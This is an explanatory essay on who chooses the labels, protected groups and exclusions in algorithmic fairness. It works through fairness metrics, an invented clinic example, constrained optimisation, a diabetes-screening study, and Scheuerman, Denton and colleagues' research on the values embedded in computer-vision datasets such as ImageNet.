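# Scheuerman, Denton and colleagues on who decides fairness in algorithmic systems

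## How labels, protected groups and exclusions enter an automated decision

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, extra medical care, release before trial or a visit from a fraud investigator. The field of algorithmic fairness studies whether such decisions treat groups of people justly, often by comparing numbers such as the share of men and the share of women whom a bank approves. Before computing those numbers, someone has to choose what outcome the model predicts, which groups to compare, and which people to count. Who makes those three choices, and who should?

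The Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, brought computer scientists, economists, lawyers and business people together for a workshop at Harvard. The workshop's report, *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), lists "who gets to decide how algorithms are designed and deployed" as a fairness concern in its own right, alongside discrimination against groups and the failure to treat people as individuals. Researchers have written formulas for discrimination and for treating similar people alike, but the question of who decides can't be expressed as a formula.

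Morgan Klaus Scheuerman is a research scientist on Sony AI's ethics team who, according to Sony AI's profile *Morgan Klaus Scheuerman*, earned a doctorate in information science at the University of Colorado Boulder and won a fellowship for work on identity characteristics in AI. Remi Denton is a computer scientist at Google with a doctorate in machine learning from New York University. According to a biography from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Denton turned to studying the histories of datasets and the norms and values behind them. Denton, Alex Hanna and others have argued that the choices made in creating a dataset reflect values. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) add that researchers lose sight of those choices once a dataset is in common use, and then treat it as neutral.

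### From a chosen outcome to a decision

Most of the systems in this debate use supervised learning, which fits a model to past cases with recorded outcomes. A bank, for example, wants to lend to creditworthy people, but no database records creditworthiness. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan point out that lenders made the idea up for their own purposes and that it isn't a property people have or lack. So the bank chooses something it can count, such as whether a borrower misses a payment. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists two more decisions at this stage: which inputs the model may use, and its "prediction universe", roughly the cases it is meant to cover.

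Choosing labels, protected groups and exclusions is a business decision as much as a technical one. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and found that its members negotiated how to define the problem as they worked, rarely with explicit moral considerations in mind.

Next the bank gathers its old loans into a table. Each row is a borrower. Most columns hold facts known at the time of application, such as income and credit history, and one column holds the label, which is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. A proxy label is a measurable outcome used in place of the one that matters, such as arrests for crime or closed sales for good work. Where no record exists, people called annotators supply the labels. Graders do this for systems that mark student essays, and any prejudice in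 their grades goes into the training data.

A learning algorithm then looks for a function $r$ that turns a person's features $x$ into a score close to the label $y$. Least squares, one of the simplest methods, picks the function that makes the total $\sum_i (r(x_i)-y_i)^2$ as small as possible. If labels are 0 or 1 and data are unlimited, the best possible score is

$$r(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x),$$

the share of people with features $x$ whose label is 1. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, illustrates this with diabetes: the score for someone 1.76 metres tall who weighs 68 kilograms is the proportion of people of that height and weight who have the disease. The score is therefore an estimate of the label and of nothing else. More data will make a bank better at predicting missed payments, but it won't turn missed payments into creditworthiness.

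To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold $t$, and the bank approves everyone whose score for repayment is at least $t$. Suppose a wrong approval costs the bank four times as much as a wrong refusal. Approving a person with score $r$ then has an expected cost of $4(1-r)$ and refusing them has an expected cost of $r$, so approval is cheaper when $r$ is above 0.8. With equal costs, the threshold would be 0.5. This calculation leaves out the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant unless the bank chooses to include it.

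The decision maker is the institution that commissions or runs the system and acts on its output. The people it decides about are decision subjects, a term used in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019). In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) distinguish the decision maker from the prediction-modeler, because the people who build a model often work in another department or company. They argue that only decisions can be fair or unfair. On this view, COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, doesn't discriminate against anyone until a judge acts on it.

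That seems right but incomplete, and it makes the decision maker responsible for the consequences. It also means that testing the model alone may not show whether the decisions are fair. CCC cites research on sentencing in Virginia in which only some judges appeared to take the risk scores into account. But a judge who does use the score relies on a label chosen by whoever built it. No step in the procedure, from choosing the outcome to setting the threshold, requires anyone to consult decision subjects.

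### Two fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats groups. To compute one, an analyst needs a protected category, which is a grouping such as race or sex across which the system should be fair, and a sensitive feature, which is the data column that records each person's group. Here, $A$ denotes that column and $D=1$ denotes the favourable decision.

Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, require that the same share of each group gets the favourable decision:

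$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=b).$$

Equal true positive rates apply the same test only to people whose label is positive, written $Y=1$:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=b).$$

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a fairness criterion called "equal opportunity". In lending, it requires that among people who would repay, the same share gets a loan in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it because they were dissatisfied with requiring equal selection rates. They noted that a company can meet that requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If the groups repay at different rates, the requirement also rules out a perfect predictor, which equal opportunity always permits.

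The case for equal selection rates is stronger when the label $Y$ is suspect, because the formula doesn't contain $Y$ and so errors in $Y$ can't distort it. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give this as one reason to prefer the metric where measurement is worse for some groups than for others. They also suggest that the choice of metric depends on whose viewpoint one takes. Grouping people by their actual outcome, as equal opportunity does, is closer to the viewpoint of decision subjects, while grouping them by the decision they received and measuring how often it was right is closer to the decision maker's.

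The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerned the COMPAS risk score. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who were not later re-arrested, COMPAS had misclassified black defendants as high risk twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that among defendants rated higher risk, about the same proportion of each race were later re-arrested. Both statements were true, and later proofs showed that no score can meet both standards unless the groups have equal re-arrest rates or prediction is perfect.

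Both sides, though, used re-arrest as the outcome. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that difference affects both calculations. The common fairness criteria share this limit because, as Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) observe in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, they depend only on the prediction, the group and the recorded outcome. Hardt and colleagues state that they assume labelled data that also record the protected attribute. Somebody else has therefore already decided what counts as the outcome, which groups exist and who is included in the data.

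### An invented clinic

The clinic in this example and its numbers are invented. It runs a programme of extra care for seriously ill patients. Its managers have no single record of who is seriously ill, so they use "high cost" as a proxy label, a detail based on a real hospital study. The programme takes everyone with that label, and the model predicts the label perfectly, so any unfairness comes from the set-up rather than from prediction error.

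Groups A and B each have 500 people, 125 of whom are seriously ill. In A, 150 people have the label, including everyone who is ill. In B, only 100 people have it, all of them ill, perhaps because ill people in B get less treatment and so run up smaller bills. The last column of the table relates to the exclusion discussed below.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B without 50 people who have no records |
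|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| Seriously ill | 125 | 125 | 115 |
| Selected | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% | 22.2% |
| True positive rate, judged by cost | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, judged by illness | 100% | 80% | 87% |

When the label is cost, the programme has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups and passes the equal opportunity test. It passes because it predicts cost perfectly, and a perfect predictor of any label scores 100% in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro counted this property in their metric's favour. When the label is illness, the rates are 100% and 80%, and 25 seriously ill people in B go without care. An auditor who works from the clinic's own table will find equal rates. To find the gap, the auditor needs a separate measure of illness, perhaps from test results, and a reason to look for it.

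The gap in selection rates, 30% in A against 20% in B, might supply the reason, but the clinic can answer that patients in A cost more. Forcing the rates together wouldn't help much either, because the clinic could add 50 healthy people from B, bring both groups to 30%, and still exclude the same 25 ill people. If it could label illness directly instead, it would select 125 people from each group. That would satisfy both metrics with the same 250 places, and 25 people in A who are not seriously ill would lose their places to 25 in B who are. The choice of label therefore decides who gets those 25 places, and adjusting the metrics afterwards can't replace it. *Classification* accepts this point. It says that meeting a criterion built on an inadequate target "does no good", and that people who can't agree on an adequate one should perhaps not use supervised learning for the task.

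Still using the cost label, group B contains a subgroup of 100 people, such as speakers of a minority language. The programme selects 5 of them (5%) and 95 of the other 400 people in B (just under 24%). An audit whose sensitive feature has only the values A and B reports a 20% selection rate for B, so its readers would not learn that the subgroup exists. If serious illness is as common in the subgroup as in the rest of B, 25 of its members are seriously ill and the programme misses at least 20 of them, which is most of B's shortfall.

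Mitchell and colleagues cite legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed employment lawsuits that ran into the same difficulty. Black women could prove neither sex discrimination, since white women had not suffered it, nor race discrimination, since black men had not. Dividing groups more finely is not a complete remedy. Someone still has to decide how finely to divide them, because categories can also be too granular or wrong, and *Classification* warns that collecting data on these categories can itself do harm.

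Excluding people from the data can change a group's measured rates by shrinking the denominator. Suppose that 50 people in B have no records at the clinic. The programme selects none of them, and 10 of them are seriously ill. An analyst then drops their rows as incomplete, which leaves 450 people in B, of whom 115 are ill. The 100 people selected now make up 22.2% of the group instead of 20%, and 87% of its ill members instead of 80%. Both gaps with A narrow, although the clinic treats nobody better than before.

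A change of this size can matter when a rule has a cut-off. American employment guidelines, as CCC describes them, treat a protected group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The same calculation can be applied to the clinic's patients, although they are not job applicants. B's rate is 67% of A's when everyone is counted and 74% when the 50 are excluded. If the analyst had excluded 84 unselected people instead, B's rate would have met the four-fifths threshold.

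People are often excluded from the data before analysis begins. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lent to them, and a court learns whether a defendant commits a new offence before trial only if a judge released that defendant. Outcomes recorded only for people who received a certain decision are called selective labels. Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways to handle them. Modellers can extend the pattern found among released defendants to everyone else, which tends to work badly where the two groups differ. Or they can trust the judges' past decisions and assume that the kinds of defendant who were never released would all have offended, which Mitchell and colleagues consider unlikely. Other people are missing from the data entirely, because they didn't apply for the loan or because a lender's screening turned them away beforehand.

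People disagree about who should make these choices. Some would leave them to the institution that makes the decisions, because it knows the programme and is accountable for the result. Scheuerman, Denton and their colleagues want dataset makers to state their choices and the values behind them, so that others can contest them. Some people would give part or all of the control to the people subject to the decisions. Critics of the institution's control also disagree about whether the problem is paternalism, self-interest or domination.

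## The case for leaving these choices to the institution that decides

When a hospital runs an extra-care programme, its doctors know which patients the programme helps, and its analysts know why some records have gaps. An outsider who picked a label without that knowledge could easily send the nurses to the wrong people. The hospital also holds the data, so anyone who proposes a different label or a finer set of groups needs its staff to test the idea.

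The institution is also the party people can blame. A rejected applicant can sue a bank, and voters can remove the politicians who run a welfare office. But if a patients' panel, a regulator, a software supplier and the hospital's managers each settled part of the design, they could blame one another if the programme passed over ill people. CCC raises a similar worry about online platforms for taxis and hotels, which have dispersed decisions so widely that it is hard to say who must ensure they comply with discrimination law.

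One argument for leaving these choices to the institution is that if it will be held responsible for a mistake, it should have the power to avoid it. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers describe a relevant case in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*. The fire department in New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion test, found that no Black candidate had scored high enough, and threw out the results for fear of breaking the law on unequal outcomes. Firefighters who had been in line for promotion sued for racial discrimination, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour. New Haven had to defend its decision in court, which an advisory panel would not have had to do.

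### Fairness as constrained optimisation

Much technical research builds in this division of labour without arguing for it. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, give a standard version. Given past cases with features $X$, a sensitive feature $A$ and a label $Y$, the task is to find a classifier $h$, a rule that turns features into a yes or a no, that makes as few errors as possible while keeping a fairness metric within a limit. If the metric is equal selection rates, the problem is

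$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H} P(h(X)\neq Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bigl|P(h(X)=1\mid A=a)-P(h(X)=1)\bigr|\le c\ \text{ for every group } a.$$

The computer finds $h$. Everything else comes from whoever sets up the problem, which in practice is usually the institution or its contractor. For the invented clinic, the inputs might be these:

| Input | What it is | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| $Y$ | The label | High cost |
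| $A$ | The sensitive feature | Membership of group A or group B |
| $X$ | What the model may use | Age, past diagnoses |
| $P$ | The population, in practice a sample of past cases | 1,000 patients, or 950 without those who have no records |
| $\mathcal H$ | The kinds of rule allowed | Cut-offs on a score |
| The constraint | The fairness metric | Equal selection rates |
| $c$ | The gap that is tolerable | 5 percentage points |

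Agarwal and colleagues solve the problem by turning the limit into a penalty. Their algorithm trains a classifier, checks which groups' rates break the limit, raises the penalty on decisions that widen the gap, and trains again. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of these classifiers whose error on the training data is close to the lowest that any mixture within the limits could achieve. The guarantee covers errors measured against $Y$, regardless of what $Y$ records.

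The clinic example shows how much this leaves open. The clinic selects 30% of group A, 20% of group B and 25% overall, so the existing programme passes with $c$ at 5 percentage points. With $c$ at zero, the clinic must select the same share of both groups, and the smallest possible number of errors is 50. It can reach that number by adding 50 people from B, dropping 50 people from A, or doing some of each. The formula treats these options as equal, although adding people extends care and dropping them withdraws it. It also counts enrolling one of the 25 seriously ill people in B who have low bills as an error, just as if that person were healthy.

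*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) also describes decision systems as designed to achieve the decision maker's goals, and studies the trade-off between those goals and fairness. It looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules for which any gain in one means a loss in the other. A hospital board could use such a frontier to see how much each degree of fairness would reduce performance on its other goals. The board would still have to choose a point on the frontier, and somebody would already have chosen the label to predict and the groups to compare.

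The algorithm would run just as well if a patients' council filled in the same table, so none of this shows that the institution *should* supply the inputs.

### Who sets the similarity measure

An older formulation takes one of the inputs away from the institution. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. A similarity measure $d(x,y)$ gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, and a classifier $M$ gives each person a probability of each outcome. The problem is then

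$$\min_M\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{o\sim M(x)}\,L(x,o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)\ \text{ for all } x,y.$$

Here $L(x,o)$ is the loss from giving person $x$ the outcome $o$, and $D$ measures how far apart two people's chances are. For a loan, $D$ can be the difference between their probabilities of approval. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 90% chance of a loan, the other must have at least an 80% chance. The method uses probabilities because a hard cut-off will separate some people who are almost identical.

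Dwork and colleagues expect $d$ to come from outside the firm. They write that typically a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. The firm can express its commercial aims through the loss function. One of their examples is an advertising network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, and Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. Under their scheme, Capital One could say which visitors it would like to reach, but the network could not give two people who are similar under $d$ very different chances of seeing a particular card.

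Dwork and colleagues, in one of the field's founding papers, don't support full institutional control. They let the firm use its knowledge of the market but give someone else the decision about who is comparable to whom. They say openly that they don't trust the vendor. An employer, for example, could deliberately invite weak minority candidates to interviews, report equal interview rates, and then hire none of them.

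But nobody has a ready-made $d$. Dwork and colleagues suggest building on existing measures such as credit scores, asking an expert panel to compare pairs of people, or letting users choose from a menu of measures that protect different attributes. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) develops the panel idea. Its experts would score only a small sample of pairs, so it offers a weaker guarantee than fair treatment for every pair. It adds that choosing the measure could require sociologists, legal scholars and specialists in the relevant field. Some of those specialists will work for banks and hospitals. Lenders also developed creditworthiness for their own purposes, so a regulator that adopted credit scores as $d$ would hand much of the choice back to them.

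### When a fairness rule harms patients

The best evidence for discretion comes from cases in which a fixed rule makes things worse. Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, and Sharad Goel, of Harvard, have worked on several such cases. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), which they wrote with Chohlas-Wood and Coots, shows that three popular rules can each harm the people they are meant to protect: ignoring race and similar characteristics, selecting equal shares of each group, and making error rates equal.

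Their main example is screening for Type 2 diabetes. Screening takes time and money, and earlier medical research suggests that it typically benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%. The researchers estimated risk from age, body mass index (a measure of weight for height) and, in some models, race and ethnicity. They used American health survey data from 2011 to 2018, covering 18,000 people.

For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, the race-blind model estimates a risk of about 1.15%, so it recommends no test, but the real rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, the model estimates 1.9% and recommends a test, although the real rate for such patients is 1.3%.

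| Rule | Asian patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Use race and screen everyone above 1.5% risk | 93% screened | 76% screened |
| Ignore race | Nearly 14% miss a test that should benefit them | About 9% get a test with a net cost |
| Screen 85% of each group | Screened only above about 2.5% risk | Screened above about 1% risk |
| Miss 0.7% of people with diabetes in each group | Screened only above 2.5% risk | Screened above 0.9% risk |

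The last two rules fail because the groups have different risks. To equalise the rates, the clinic has to test white patients who are unlikely to benefit and refuse Asian patients who probably would. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses the economists' term "Pareto dominated" for a policy when some feasible alternative is at least as good on everyone's preferences and better on someone's. Judged only by each group's expected health, all three rules appear to be Pareto dominated. Screening isn't rationed in this example, so testing one patient doesn't take a test away from another.

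The 14% figure makes the harm sound larger than it is. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) reports that including race changes the recommendation for only a small fraction of patients overall. Those patients have risks near the threshold, where a test does little net good or harm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also accept that using race in medicine could encourage false beliefs about innate differences, and that someone could reasonably give this more weight than the gain in accuracy.

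A hospital could still cite these results against a regulator who wanted to impose one metric on every programme, but they don't show that hospitals choose well when left alone. Common diabetes risk calculators already ignore race, so medicine has often adopted the harmful rule itself. In Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Nyarko describes decision makers who define what they think is a fair process, stick to it, and end up harming marginalised groups, a warning that applies to institutions as much as to regulators.

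Chohlas-Wood and colleagues don't think expertise identifies a single right answer when money is short. They simulate a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more. If the city aims only to get as many people as possible to court, it gains 730 appearances and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides, compared with 710 appearances if it gives them half.

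The researchers put this choice to 144 Americans. The most common choice was the even split. Only 19% preferred the policy with the most appearances, which an administrator concerned solely with attendance would have picked. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat such polls as one input among several, and warn that even identifying whom to ask is hard.

### Attitudes to blind algorithms

A court or hospital might see that using race would help Black people and still avoid it, because the public thinks it is wrong. Nyarko and colleagues tested how firm that view is. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,009 American adults, a sample representative by sex, age and ethnicity, about tools that estimate how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial. Half the respondents chose between a tool that used race and one that was blind to it, and the other half made the same choice for gender. The researchers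 scored their answers from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the tool that used race or gender).

The researchers randomly varied what people read first. A control group of 126 got no further information. Another 120 read a short passage in which experts argue that blindness can hurt Black or female defendants. In the version about race, the experts argued that police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go, so three earlier arrests are weaker evidence that a Black man is dangerous, and a blind tool overestimates his risk. A further 613 people saw the results of a hypothetical study in which the blind tool released half of each group, while the other tool released 30%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 70% of Black or female defendants.

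In the control group, 90% preferred the race-blind tool and 65% preferred the gender-blind one; 76% of the group strongly preferred the race-blind tool. Among people who had read the experts' argument, the average answer was close to zero for both race and gender. Surveys of 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers found shifts of similar size. Among those who saw the hypothetical study, support for using race or gender rose with the share of Black or female defendants released. When the race-specific tool released fewer Black defendants than the blind one, answers were almost identical to the control group's, apparently because respondents had already assumed that using race would keep more Black people in jail.

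Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people value blindness for the results they expect from it, not as an absolute rule. That seems right for a good share of respondents. But an average near zero means people were divided or unsure, and they had read only one side of the argument. Those who saw release rates learned nothing about the effect on public safety.

The experiment gives some support to institutional control, because the institution can find out how blindness affects release rates and most of the public can't. But reading a short passage was enough to change people's answers. Computer scientists and lawyers also began with much the same preferences as everyone else and changed them about as much, so professional training didn't lead them to a different view.

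Nyarko and colleagues also want limits on institutions' discretion. They suggest building two models, one with the protected characteristic and one without, and using the first only if it leaves the protected group better off. To prevent abuse, the law could make excluding the characteristic the default and require strong evidence from anyone who wants to include it. They note that the New Haven ruling leaves it unclear whether such a comparison is legal.

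### What expertise can't settle

The diabetes researchers could compare their models with the truth because the survey included blood tests. Many decision makers have no comparable data. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) separate the qualities an institution would like to judge, such as an applicant's ability, from the measurements it has, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so any claim that a procedure is fair needs an assumption about how they relate to the measurements.

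Friedler and colleagues examine two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the data accurately reflect how alike or different people are. "We're all equal" means that every group has nearly the same spread of the underlying quality. They prove that treating people with similar data similarly is fair to individuals under the first assumption. Under the second, giving groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination. Each method can fail if an institution uses it under the other assumption.

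Suppose that applicants to a university from one group average 600 on an admissions test and those from another average 500. If the scores are accurate, a university that admits both groups at the same rate will turn away stronger applicants from the first group and take weaker ones from the second. If the groups are equally able and the test understates the second group's ability, a university that admits by score will turn away able people because of a flaw in the test. The admissions office sees the same scores in both cases, so it can't tell from the scores alone which case it faces.

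Research on the test might help. Friedler and colleagues cite evidence that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students. But "we're all equal" can also mean that the groups do differ at 18, because they went to different schools, and that the university should treat them as if they didn't differ. That is a view about what a university is for, so no study of the test could refute it, and an admissions officer's knowledge of admissions won't prove it right or wrong.

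The two assumptions don't cover every case. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that a biased test can exaggerate a gap that is partly real. Neither method is safe in that case. Dwork and colleagues' approach also relies on an assumption. Friedler and colleagues class it under "what you see is what you get", because a regulator can't know the true distance between two people unless the data reflect it. If a regulator makes the choice instead of the firm, the regulator has to make the assumption.

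### Someone must still choose

Defenders of institutional control can accept all this and reply that the clinic still has 250 places to fill. CCC makes the related point that because fairness metrics conflict, any choice will violate somebody's idea of fairness, with or without an algorithm. A citizens' panel would face the same conflict as the hospital's board and would probably know less about the programme.

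Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for broader public participation in governing AI. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that eight common sceptical arguments of this kind are misconceptions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, sees both benefits and risks in a narrower kind of discretion, letting staff override an algorithm. Staff can use what they learn from the person in front of them, but they can also make decisions worse where quality depends mostly on accurate prediction. This is a case for trusting advisers with individual students, but it leaves open who should choose the label or the groups.

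The reply is right that nobody can avoid choosing, since a clinic that keeps its old settings has chosen them. But that doesn't mean the clinic must make every choice. Different people could fill in different rows of the table of inputs, and if the table named who filled in each row, the public could see whose choice had gone wrong. Courts already hold banks to discrimination laws that the banks didn't write.

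Liability also protects only people who know they have lost something. The invented clinic records the seriously ill people it misses as correctly refused, so those people would have little reason to sue.

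## What Scheuerman, Denton and colleagues found about the values in datasets

The patients the invented clinic misses can't object to its cost label unless they know somebody chose it. Scheuerman, Denton and their colleagues see the same problem in the datasets that machine learning researchers share. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) argue that a dataset comes from many judgements, including which task it serves, which examples it contains, what categories they are sorted into, and who sorts them. If the makers don't write these judgements down, other people are more likely to take the dataset for a natural record of the world than for one view of it.

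"Values" here means whatever a dataset's makers treat as important or good, such as low cost or privacy. A dataset can reflect such values even if nobody who worked on it was prejudiced.

### Where the idea comes from

*Do Datasets Have Politics?* adapts its title from "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner argued that the design of a physical thing can determine who has power over whom. His best-known example was a set of bridges on Long Island. He said the planner Robert Moses had made them too low for buses, keeping poor and Black New Yorkers away from a public beach. Historians have since disputed the story, but Winner's broader argument spread widely.

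Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made a related argument about classification. They studied systems such as the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of codes for illnesses and causes of death, and argued that the choice of categories is political. People who work with such a system every day tend to stop noticing it, though people it fits badly may be constantly aware of it.

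Denton and colleagues applied this to machine learning in their 2020 research programme. They call datasets "infrastructure" because other tools depend on them and users come to take them for granted. A training dataset fixes the categories a model can recognise, and often what each label means. Researchers compare their models on shared datasets called benchmarks, and a better score on a famous benchmark comes to count as progress in itself. A convenient dataset can also become a simple stand-in for something more complicated, as the fruit fly is in biology. Because researchers move between universities and companies, their datasets and habits end up in commercial products.

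The programme borrows a method called genealogy from the philosopher Michel Foucault, which traces how a practice that people now take for granted came about. It asks four questions:

1. How do dataset developers describe and justify the decisions they make?
2. What are the histories of benchmark datasets, and what circumstances shaped them?
3. How do benchmark datasets become authoritative, and how does that affect research?
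4. What working practices, norms and routines currently shape how people collect, curate and annotate data?

Denton and colleagues wanted the answers to help other people contest datasets. They warn that showing outsiders the inside of a system is a Pyrrhic victory if they can't change it. They also reject more data as the sole cure for discriminatory systems, since gathering it can mean collecting even more from groups already heavily watched.

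Denton later worked on the third question with Bernard Koch of the University of California, Los Angeles, and two others. Communications of the ACM reports that they analysed five years of entries on Papers With Code, a website that links papers to their software and data. Eight datasets, including ImageNet, each appeared more than 500 times, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers. A questionable choice by the makers of one of those eight therefore affects hundreds of papers.

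### The history of ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million pictures in some 20,000 categories. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students finished the first version in 2009, and it became the most influential benchmark in computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images and video. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021) analysed the main texts about ImageNet's creation and impact. They found that the assumptions behind ImageNet and similar datasets rest on three themes: accumulating ever more data, constructing meaning computationally, and making some of the labour invisible.

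*Lines of Sight*, a magazine essay from the same group (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), illustrates these themes by describing how Li built her dataset. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree, so that "chair" comes under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". Her team typed WordNet's nouns into search engines and collected the resulting pictures. They then hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to confirm that a picture labelled "cat" showed a cat. WordNet therefore determined which categories existed, search engines determined which pictures represented them, and the dataset reduced thousands of small decisions by paid workers to a single column of labels.

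WordNet's nouns for people included slurs. When a journalist uploaded her photograph to a website running a model trained on ImageNet, the model labelled her with one. ImageNet's creators then removed some of the categories for people. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, discuss the newest version's criteria, "safety" (roughly, whether a category is inoffensive) and "imageability" (roughly, whether a picture can show it). These filters deal with the worst words, but Luccioni and Crawford argue that any dataset that sorts people into a fixed set of identities by appearance alone has a more basic problem.

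Some judgements in a dataset are harder to recognise than slurs, such as how to combine several annotators' answers into one label. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tried to rebuild ImageNet by following its published method, even using images from the same period. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey that Denton and Hanna co-wrote, report that the new dataset had different statistical properties from the old one, mostly because of how the team combined annotators' answers. Suppose ten people look at a photograph and seven say that it shows a bowl. The photograph is included as a bowl if six must agree, but left out if eight must. Recht's team found that different thresholds produced vastly different datasets.

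This is some of the best evidence for the general view because it comes from an attempt to repeat the work, not from a reading of texts. The result can change without any annotator making a mistake, so Paullada and colleagues prefer the term "target labels" to "ground truth". The experiment shows only that somebody had to pick a threshold, not that the original one was wrong or harmed anyone.

### How the 2021 study worked

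*Do Datasets Have Politics?* addresses the first of the four questions, about what developers say they did. Scheuerman and colleagues started with 50,694 computer vision papers from the proceedings of IEEE, an engineering association that publishes most of the field's main conferences. They used the papers' keywords to list tasks, such as recognising faces or detecting pedestrians. For each task, they picked five papers at random and noted which datasets those papers used. They then followed references to other datasets and added some from an existing list of face datasets, for a total of 487 datasets.

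From these they took the 13 datasets with more than 4,000 citations, plus 100 others chosen in proportion to the number of datasets of each type. The sample had 113 datasets: 47 of faces, 25 of bodies and 41 for tasks unrelated to the human body. They treated two major ImageNet papers separately, so they had 114 publications to read.

Scheuerman, Denton and colleagues analysed the datasets' documentation in two ways. In the structured coding, they used publications, websites and slides to record 95 variables for each dataset, such as whether it contained human subjects and whether anyone could still download it. In the thematic coding, they pulled out every statement that expressed what the makers thought important, labelled these line by line, and grouped the labels into themes. For example, they counted a sentence in an ImageNet paper about getting "accurate" annotations as evidence of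 what ImageNet's makers wanted from data.

| What the documentation included | Number |
|---|---|
| Some description of the annotators | 40 of 63 publications that used human annotation |
| Annotators' demographics | 5 of 63 |
| Whether annotators were paid | 4 of 63 |
| Ethics review | 5 of 100 datasets with human subjects |
| Any consideration of privacy | 5 of 100 |
| Social or demographic make-up of the people shown | 41 of 100 |
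| A new algorithm | 97 of 114 publications |
| A permanent identifier for the dataset | 3 of 114 |

Scheuerman's separate studies of race and gender categories in face datasets had found similar gaps. The short length of dataset papers doesn't easily explain the gaps in the table, since 97 of the 114 publications had room for a new algorithm. On average, 41% of a publication's paragraphs described the dataset, but some publications were almost entirely about the data and others barely discussed it.

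### Four trade-offs

From the counts and the themes together, Scheuerman and colleagues infer that computer vision prizes four values and neglects a counterpart to each.

They call the first trade-off efficiency over care. Efficiency means getting data and labels quickly and cheaply, and care means taking time over decisions and over the people they affect. One team wanted pictures of faces before and after plastic surgery, but people were unwilling to share them for privacy reasons, so the team took pictures from the web. Another team announced that its labels had cost less than $250 in total on Mechanical Turk. The makers of CAFE, a collection of children's facial expressions, asked parents for consent and went through an ethics review. Scheuerman and colleagues want other teams to ask permission from copyright holders or the people pictured, pay annotators and data subjects, seek ethics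 review, and control access to sensitive data. They accept that this may be slower, but cite research in which good answers on Mechanical Turk required pay above the minimum wage.

Universality over contextuality concerns how much of the world makers say their dataset represents. The makers of one collection of faces from the internet called their age estimator "universal owing to the diversity and richness of Internet images". But the internet has more pictures of some people than of others, and a bigger collection won't necessarily fix that. The makers of a dataset from NOAA, the American ocean agency, wanted only to recognise live fish in fisheries, so they knew which images they needed and how to classify them. Scheuerman, Denton and colleagues propose building datasets for a particular place, period, culture or community, and interviewing or observing the people who will use them before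 collecting any data.

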